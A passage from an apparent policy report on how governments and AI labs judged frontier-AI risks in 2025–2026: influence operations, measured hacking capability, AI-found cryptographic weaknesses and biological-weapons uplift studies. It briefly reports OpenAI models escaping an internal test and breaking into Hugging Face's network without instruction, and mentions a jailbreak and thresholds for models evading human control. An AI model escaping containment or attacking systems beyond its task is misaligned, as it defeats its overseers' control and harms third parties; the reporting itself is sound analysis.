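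OpenAI's sample is skewed because the company sees only what passes through its own models and probably catches careless operators more often than careful ones. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that China's own strategy favours Chinese open models run locally, which no American company can watch. OpenAI also had an interest in the report's subject, because one of the Chinese networks was attacking the construction of data centres, which OpenAI wants to build. CyberScoop noted this interest but added that the report did not blame foreigners for Americans' opposition to data centres.

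Two official counts also measure output rather than how many people believed it. In May 2025, VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, attributed 77 operations since August 2023 to Storm-1516. The EU's diplomatic service recorded 505 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2024, involving about 38,000 channels.

### Why nobody can count the votes

Suppose 200,000 Texas voters saw the Talarico video and 2% of them switched to his opponent because of it. Those 4,000 people would change the gap between the candidates by 8,000 votes, or a tenth of a percentage point if 8 million people voted. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could not reliably detect even a change thirty times as large.

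If researchers chose at random who saw the video, about 10,000 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a two-point difference. In a real election, viewers are not chosen at random. The people who saw the video probably followed more political accounts than those who did not, and many may have already disliked Talarico, so a simple comparison of the two groups would attribute to the video opinions that viewers already held. They also saw hundreds of other messages that week.

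Researchers seldom even know who belongs in which group. X has records of which accounts played the video, but not of how their owners voted. Many of the 850,000 viewers lived outside Texas, and that figure leaves out people who heard the accusation from Gemini or a neighbour without watching the video.

Gregory Eady and colleagues matched a survey of about 1,500 Americans to the posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election campaign. They reported in 2023 that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russian accounts, and that these users were mostly strong Republicans. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. This is the best reason to think that most influence operations achieve little. However, the sample was too small to rule out an effect that could matter in a very close race, and people in a St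 Petersburg office wrote the posts, years before language models could.

Governments sometimes have to respond to a suspected influence operation without knowing how much it affected the vote. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, had unexpectedly won. Declassified intelligence described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in his support two weeks before the vote. The documents included considerable detail about accounts and payments but did not establish how many Romanians had voted for him because of them.

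### Washington stops watching

Until 2025, several American offices watched for influence operations. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which opened in 2022 under the Director of National Intelligence, combined the intelligence agencies' information on foreign attempts to sway the public. The FBI had a Foreign Influence Task Force, and the State Department had an office that tracked foreign propaganda. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped states protect their elections. These offices could respond quickly, as they did in October 2024, when a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. A day later, the Director's office, the FBI and CISA announced that Russians had made it.

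The second Trump administration closed or cut all of these. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force, and CISA placed on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. CISA then stopped funding the centre that election offices used to share information about threats. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office in April. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was winding down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moving its core functions elsewhere in her organisation. She called it redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech.

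The free-speech case against these offices is stronger than their defenders usually admit. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned Facebook about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family. Facebook then limited the spread of a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that the story had not been Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have limited it. Officials had not ordered Facebook to do so, but an FBI warning carries weight with a company that the government regulates. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over such contacts because the plaintiffs could not tie their injuries to the officials, so it did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

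Foreign operators also prefer arguments that citizens already make. The Chinese network that complained about data centres and electricity bills was repeating something many Americans sincerely believe, so an agency that searches for that argument will end up monitoring Americans who make it.

Defenders answer that someone has to look for the foreign sponsor, and that only a government can intercept the orders and trace the money. Graphika can recognise Storm-1516's style, and OpenAI can read what an operator typed into ChatGPT, but neither can intercept phone calls in Moscow. Brandt, who used to direct the Center, argues that influence campaigns do best when there is no authoritative rebuttal, which suggests that an official statement is most useful in the first day.

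The two sides are partly talking about different activities. Tracing who paid for a video and publishing the answer, as in the Bucks County announcement, doesn't restrict anyone's speech. Asking a platform to take down a post is much harder to defend. Congress could have banned takedown requests while still allowing officials to trace videos and publish their findings. Publication is also risky because a false attribution to Russia can discredit a true story a week before an election, but officials can at least be held to a public statement afterwards. In the Talarico case, the public attribution came from private researchers, who are accountable only to their clients and readers.

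### Two companies, two decisions

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. The second version, published on 15 April 2025, dropped persuasion.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the capabilities the company will track. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions across society. The company said it would address those risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

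The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the only technical ground for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. He objected that people might be unable to stop or undo persuasion once it had begun. OpenAI's definition of severe harm seems at least as important. A foreign power could swing a national election without killing anyone or destroying property, so the harm might not count as severe. OpenAI applied its definition correctly, but the definition doesn't cover damage to a political system. As a result, no score on a persuasion test obliges OpenAI to hold a model back. Its investigators find out about misuse once people are already using the model.

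Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. The company's stated reason was that it could now build on its research into how AI manipulates people. The EU's guidance for AI companies also lists harmful manipulation as a risk.

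To test for harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind ran nine studies with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. It told models to manipulate participants' choices about investments and dietary supplements, among other things. Success in one area did not predict success in another, and the models were least effective on health. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory need not predict behaviour outside it, and calls the threshold exploratory. The studies do not establish how a model would perform in an election. If results do not carry over from investments to supplements, they may not carry over to voting either.

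Google also commits to less on manipulation than on other risks. In April 2026 it added a lower tier of thresholds to catch significant harm before it becomes severe. The new tier covers weapons of mass destruction and models that might evade human control, but not manipulation, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI. OpenAI started rewriting its own framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

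## Hacking and code-breaking

AISI can measure how well an AI model hacks, whereas nobody can count the votes that an influence operation changes. In late 2025 and early 2026, models improved at hacking faster than the institute had estimated, and then faster than its revised estimate. By June 2026, the leaders of six cyber security agencies were telling companies they had only months to prepare. Code-breaking caused alarm even more quickly. In July, an AI model badly weakened a proposed American standard for digital signatures, and in December the NSA told the operators of the country's most sensitive systems to replace their encryption faster.

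### A trend that kept speeding up

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking ability by task length, the human working time of the longest tasks a model can complete. The model attempts a collection of small tasks, each of which requires it to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses the model's success rates across all the tasks to estimate the task length beyond which the model succeeds less than 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

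AISI then fits a curve with a constant doubling time to the results of the best models from each period. In November 2025 it estimated that the task length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason before they answer.

The difference between the estimates compounds, because something that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Over 18 months, the November estimate gives 2^(18/8), or about 4.8, and the February estimate gives 2^(18/4.7), or about 14. The table applies both estimates to a starting point of 16 minutes and shows how far the February estimate could move if AISI left out any one model.

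| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | 16 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025) | 4.8 times | 1.3 hours |
| 5.0 months (February, slowest variant) | 12 times | 3.2 hours |
| 4.7 months (February 2026) | 14 times | 3.8 hours |
| 4.1 months (February, fastest variant) | 21 times | 5.6 hours |

Someone who used the November rate to plan for the hacking tools of May 2027 would have prepared for about a third of what the February rate implies. The ratio between the two projections doubles roughly every 11 months, so the choice of rate matters most for slow work such as replacing old government computers. After five years, the faster projection would be nearly 40 times the slower one if both trends lasted that long, though AISI doesn't offer its curve as a forecast. METR's separate measurements of software tasks support the faster rate, since AISI calculates that they imply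 a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the test had few tasks hard enough to challenge the models. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and completed the sixth when AISI let it use more text.

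Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview came out about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. Six tasks are too few to estimate a new doubling time from, especially as AISI had few human timings for them. However, a government that waited for a precise figure would have waited until the test was no longer useful.

AISI limits each attempt at the test to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but it allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks. An attacker willing to use more tokens would therefore get better results than the published task lengths suggest. But the test is also easier than a real attack, because its tasks cover only some of the skills needed and no defender is trying to stop the model.

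The results also go out of date when a developer updates an existing model. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version AISI tested first. It was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that tests a model only once, just before its release, could miss an improvement of this size.

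### The Senate and the classified systems

Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* summarises AISI's first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking problems. In a simulated 32-step attack, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

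Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave selected companies and agencies access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic also demonstrated the model live at a closed-door briefing for the House Homeland Security Committee.

On 11 June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* gives a more cautious account from an unnamed official. The official confirmed that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive government systems and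 that it had identified weaknesses within hours, but added that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

Finding a weakness is different from breaking in, and a classified network usually has further defences behind the first flaw. The official's version is more plausible because it describes what the exercise measured, while Warner was repeating a conversation to make a political argument. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that he was calling for compulsory testing of advanced models before release. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes him at greater length, thanking God that the company was Anthropic and warning against relying on voluntary tests by a less ethical company.

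Social media users then turned Warner's remark into a claim that an AI had breached the NSA. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, had quoted Warner accurately, but he said that people had stripped the line of crucial context, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The NSA probably ran the test on replicas of its networks, according to Virtual Uncle, an unsigned blog. That would be sensible, but the blog offers no evidence for it.

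Even the cautious version is serious, because the NSA's job includes securing these systems and its specialists had presumably been looking for such weaknesses for years. An exercise that finds new ones within hours is evidence about the agency's defences as well as about the model.

### The export order

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted version of its more advanced Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

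The department did not publish its reason. In an August letter, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) wrote that the department had invoked a rarely used power and cited an undisclosed security concern. Later accounts described the concern as a narrow jailbreak, a trick for getting a model past its refusals. Virtual Uncle argues that the real worry was the model's hacking ability, since a company can fix a jailbreak but not a model that is too good at finding flaws. The two explanations are compatible, because a jailbreak would hardly have led to an export order if the model had been bad at hacking.

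More than 100 security experts and executives, some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to withdraw the order. They said the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking away a defensive tool without good reason helped America's adversaries. Many used AI for their own security work, so they had an interest in keeping access. AISI's results partly support their claim that the models were not uniquely good. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on the long tasks and matched its first score on the 32-step attack. But only Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, so the claim was stronger for everyday security work than for the hardest tests.

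The order also applied to America's closest intelligence allies. It cut off AISI from models the institute was testing, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. The United States acted out of fear of AI hacking, but it interrupted the work of one of the few public bodies able to measure that threat. An exemption for allied testers would have avoided this without giving the models to anyone else. Ten days before the cutoff, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing.

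### "Not years, it is months"

Ten days after the export order, the cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes countries issued a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Two of its six signatures are American, from the NSA and CISA. The officials expected frontier models to exceed industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

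The chiefs gave companies five instructions: disconnect systems that need not be online, patch faster, replace software that no longer gets updates, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new, but argued that AI shortens the time defenders have to fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. A company that patches every month may have been safe enough when building an attack took six weeks, but it isn't when building one takes two days.

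The chiefs gave no figures, named no model and did not say how they knew. They had AISI's trend and possibly the results of the classified exercise, but an outsider could not tell from the text how strong the evidence was. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* complaint that the agencies had in effect described an arms race between attackers and their targets without making clear what governments were doing to help.

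The complaint had some merit in Washington. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, reports that CISA had lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025 and that the administration wanted to cut its budget further. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, signed the Five Eyes warning six days after Warner pressed him about the cuts.

In July, according to Warner, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another organisation's network without being told to. The organisation was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Warner used the incident to argue that the federal government could not stay passive.

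In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model, which had not taken part in the break-in, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under the company's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

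### The autumn attacks and the December test

In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol on Easy challenges, where the success rate rose from 14% to 63%. On Medium challenges it rose from 15% to 30%. On a separate test of complete attacks, which included recovering from failures, the average rose from 27% to 59%. So the model had become much more dependable at work that a competent human could already do. This matters because most criminals don't need a brilliant attack if they can carry out ordinary ones quickly and cheaply.

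Agencies reported such attacks in the autumn. The British NCSC reported a marked rise from September and found faster, cheaper versions of familiar methods. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose at least sevenfold, although the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, *Newsweek* reported.

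The Five Eyes were right about the timing, as the first reported increase came about three months after their warning. They were less accurate about the form, at least so far, because the NCSC saw more ordinary hacking rather than a transformation of it. The increase also came five months after AISI reported on Mythos Preview, and open models usually trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. But this match may be a coincidence, because low-cost attacks needed far less skill than Mythos Preview had shown.

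In AISI's result of 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every run, but its safeguards were off, nobody was defending the target, and a setup error gave it a head start. AISI said in its earlier post that it was developing tests with active defences. Until it publishes results from them, nobody outside government can tell how much a competent security team would slow such a model down.

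### HAWK and the weaknesses nobody will describe

Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the product. Anyone who could solve these problems could read private messages or forge digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent something. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST, the American standards body, has been choosing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different problems.

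HAWK, a method of signing messages, was a candidate for one of these standards and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report.

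Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking it. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore reduces the work by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. But nobody had put HAWK into use, so the attack exposed no one's messages. The review process worked as intended, and an AI model found the flaw.

More discoveries followed, and a week of announcements about them confused almost everyone. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) gives a day-by-day account. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers replied that the attack was not practical. On Wednesday, the NSA (2026) advised everyone who owns, runs or supplies "National Security Systems", the government's most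 sensitive computers, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

There were two sets of discoveries. Monday's public set concerned the new encryption, but only in theory. The private set concerned some of the older encryption that already protects the internet, and the companies later said that it did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. To an outsider, the NSA therefore seemed to be telling people to hurry towards the kind of encryption that Anthropic had just attacked. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) found no immediate threat from the public discovery but warned against dismissing it.

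With little information available, rumours spread, including a claim that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a mathematical question with large consequences for encryption. Bitcoin fell sharply, and shares in security companies soared. By Saturday a US official was assuring reporters that "bank accounts are not being drained".

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that day (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

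The companies didn't name the affected systems or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. That is sensible, but outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are. The best public evidence is the companies' decision to move their own computers to post-quantum cryptography sooner. They had planned to finish several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Such a move is expensive and disruptive, so they probably believe the danger is real, but not days away.

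Governments took official notice of the threat to encryption already in use before any public demonstration that it could be broken. By the usual test, the capability to break it has not arrived.

### The reported pause

On 3 December, *The New York Times* reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The companies did not mention a pause in their statement two days later.

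The NSA responded on 8 December that it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked for cryptography research to stop or narrow (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). A pause in one small field would hardly slow AI in general, so the agency's answer is compatible with the newspaper's report.

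A pause in research is attractive because it would limit how many weaknesses have to be kept secret. Each new weakness is dangerous until millions of computers have changed their encryption, which takes years, and a thief or a careless employee could reveal it in an afternoon. If researchers find weaknesses faster than anyone can replace the affected systems, the number of secrets to protect keeps growing. Those secrets are also easier to guard when a small team holds them than when two large companies do.

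Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, argued against slowing down (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She wanted careful disclosure but thought nobody could assume that such discoveries would stay inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop, rivals can find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. Cryptographers also trust a system largely because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she saw the findings as a reason to build defences that are easy to change, not as evidence that current encryption is failing.

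HAWK supports her side. If nobody had attacked it in July, governments might have adopted it and then had to replace it at great expense. The companies also found their private weaknesses while testing what unreleased models could do. A complete halt would therefore have stopped some of the testing through which the government learned of the problem, without removing any ability the models already had.

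The two positions are closer than the headlines made them seem. The NSA reportedly wanted a small team to continue, and Goldwasser did not want the companies to publish everything. They differ mainly over who decides what that team may study and whom it may tell. The NSA's two jobs conflict here, because a weakness that only the agency knows about helps it read foreign messages. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Restricting the details of attacks on encryption in use is reasonable, but it is harder to defend letting an agency that benefits from such attacks decide alone how long to restrict them.

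### Why officials noticed so quickly

Hacking and code-breaking tests usually have a clear result. A model either gets into the network or doesn't, and if it claims to have forged a signature, ordinary software can check the forgery in moments. AISI's 12 runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 in model use, at the median price of $168 per run. By contrast, AISI's contest between AI and human persuaders took seven months and thousands of paid volunteers to detect differences of a few points. Even a clear result can be misreported when the test conditions are secret. One exercise found weaknesses in classified systems, but by the time the public heard about it, it was being described as a break-in.

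The companies also knew whom to call. The NSA has employed code-breakers since its foundation, and the NCSC exists to warn British organisations about hacking. Experts there could judge a discovery without relying on the company that reported it. Governments also had a plan for responding, because they had spent years preparing for quantum computers. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a June order from the White House budget office, had already required federal agencies to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption. Operators of the most sensitive systems faced a deadline on 1 January, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). In December, the NSA therefore only had to tell people to carry out an existing policy faster.

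Above all, these capabilities threatened the computers of the people who received the warning. An intelligence chief who learns that a model has found vulnerabilities in classified networks does not need a study of how the public might be harmed. The agency can inspect the vulnerabilities and has the authority and money to fix them.

The same closeness lets a government act on a capability long before outsiders know about it. Rudd told Warner about the classified systems in private, and the NSA declined to comment once the story was public. The companies say they reported their cryptographic discoveries promptly, but they are withholding the dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the NSA had known about the discoveries when it issued its advice in December.

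## Help with biological weapons

Governments began testing models for their ability to help with biological weapons in 2023, based on a forecast. By December 2026, nobody had publicly shown that a model could take an untrained person all the way to a working weapon. On encryption, governments acted after AI companies had told officials about actual weaknesses.

### Why governments did not wait

Nobody can recall a contagious virus the way a company can restore its files after a break-in, so a small chance of an epidemic can justify precautions that the same chance of a data theft would not. A public demonstration is the usual sign that a capability has arrived, but here it would be a serious crime, and researchers can test only harmless substitutes. A government that waited for proof would therefore get it only from an attack or from the arrest of someone preparing one.

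Governments had little to argue about, either. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing or keeping such weapons, and nearly every country has joined it. No agency could openly want this capability as the Pentagon wanted document analysis. However, the treaty has no inspectors, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably still run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Britain and the United States also employed scientists who worked on defence against such weapons and could judge whether a model's answer was dangerous.

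In June 2023, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues reported that in an hour, chatbots had given students without scientific training information relevant to causing a pandemic. In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might supply the missing pieces for large-scale biological attacks. In October, President Biden ordered companies to report on their most powerful models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the computing-power threshold for reporting was a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, but his AI plan that July also called for testing models for biological risks.

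The period Amodei named has passed without public proof that he was right. His company also sells AI, so it benefits from making AI sound powerful. Esvelt had no model to sell and did not share that incentive.

### From a right answer to a weapon

Exam questions about virology test a model's knowledge. Troubleshooting is harder, because the model has to work out why an experiment failed from an incomplete description or a photograph. An attack would require far more, because someone would have to obtain materials without alerting anyone, do delicate work by hand for weeks, produce enough of a dangerous agent and then spread it. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, but its repeated attempts to use biological weapons had no known victims. The cult did kill people with nerve gas.

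The AI Security Institute's question tests cover knowledge and troubleshooting.

| Skill | Experts' score | First model to beat the experts | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | About 61% |
| Troubleshooting experiments | 44% | Mid-2024 | About 83% |
| Troubleshooting from photographs | 42% to 64%, depending on the task | Mid-2025 | Not published |

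In late 2024 the institute also found that models could write laboratory instructions that its graders rated feasible, and it confirmed some of them in a real laboratory. It still warned that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the help a PhD researcher can give in the laboratory.

The institute has published only two sentences on hands-on laboratory work. Novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard tasks when they had access to an AI model, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The institute did not give success rates or say how similar novices performed without AI.

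### The trial of 153 novices

That comparison came from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone came to a laboratory for four hours each weekday for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones.

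The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching others.

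With only nine successes in total, different outcomes for one or two people could have reversed the main result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

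Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, expresses some confidence that AI had no large effect in mid-2025. That is a fair reading, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

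### How all these results can be true

The institute's finding that novices succeed with AI is consistent with the trial, because more than half of the trial's internet-only group also learned to grow cells. A novice's success with a model therefore doesn't show that they needed it. The link between heavier use and success is also ambiguous, since a determined person both asks more questions and tries harder. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells.

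Tests that compare models with experts also use questions that experts wrote, but a novice often doesn't know what to ask, and can't tell when the answer is wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found this problem even in work done entirely on a computer. In the study, 57 people with little biology experience had up to 13 hours to solve hard problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Yet the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. The multiple also sounds more impressive than the accuracy scores, which rose from about 5% to 17% according to *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the study.

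A gain at one stage of a long job can also have little effect on the overall success rate. Suppose AI caused the whole difference in growing cells and had no other effect. The internet group's overall success rate would then rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or about one more person in a group of 77, which is too small a change for a trial of this size to detect.

People who already have training may gain more from AI than novices. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, so experts are a real threat. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write plans for hazardous work. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that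 AI agents can run specialised biological design software for people who could not use it themselves, and can also let experts try far more designs. The laboratory trial of novices did not measure this second effect, which is probably the one that matters most for a state weapons programme.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. Assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on a particular troubleshooting test, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Even at only 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that would raise the average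 from 300 deaths a year to 1,500.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the novice trial's results before they were known.

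| Who predicted | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts underestimated how soon models would pass the test and overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. The virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is to learn.

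After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. But they expected a repeat to find a success rate with AI of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Their starting estimate of 0.3% is surprisingly low, because by then o3 had already passed the test that, according to the earlier survey, would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys asked different people, and Parry and colleagues used a slightly broader definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But it looks as if people who see a model pass a test tend to conclude that the test was too easy. That would be a problem for any government that plans to act when a model reaches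 a certain score. Forecasters in the later survey also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

### Company thresholds in late 2026

Companies have had to decide how to release models without a consensus on the risk. Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 would help significantly with weapons, but its *System card* (2025) recorded that the company could not rule this out, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

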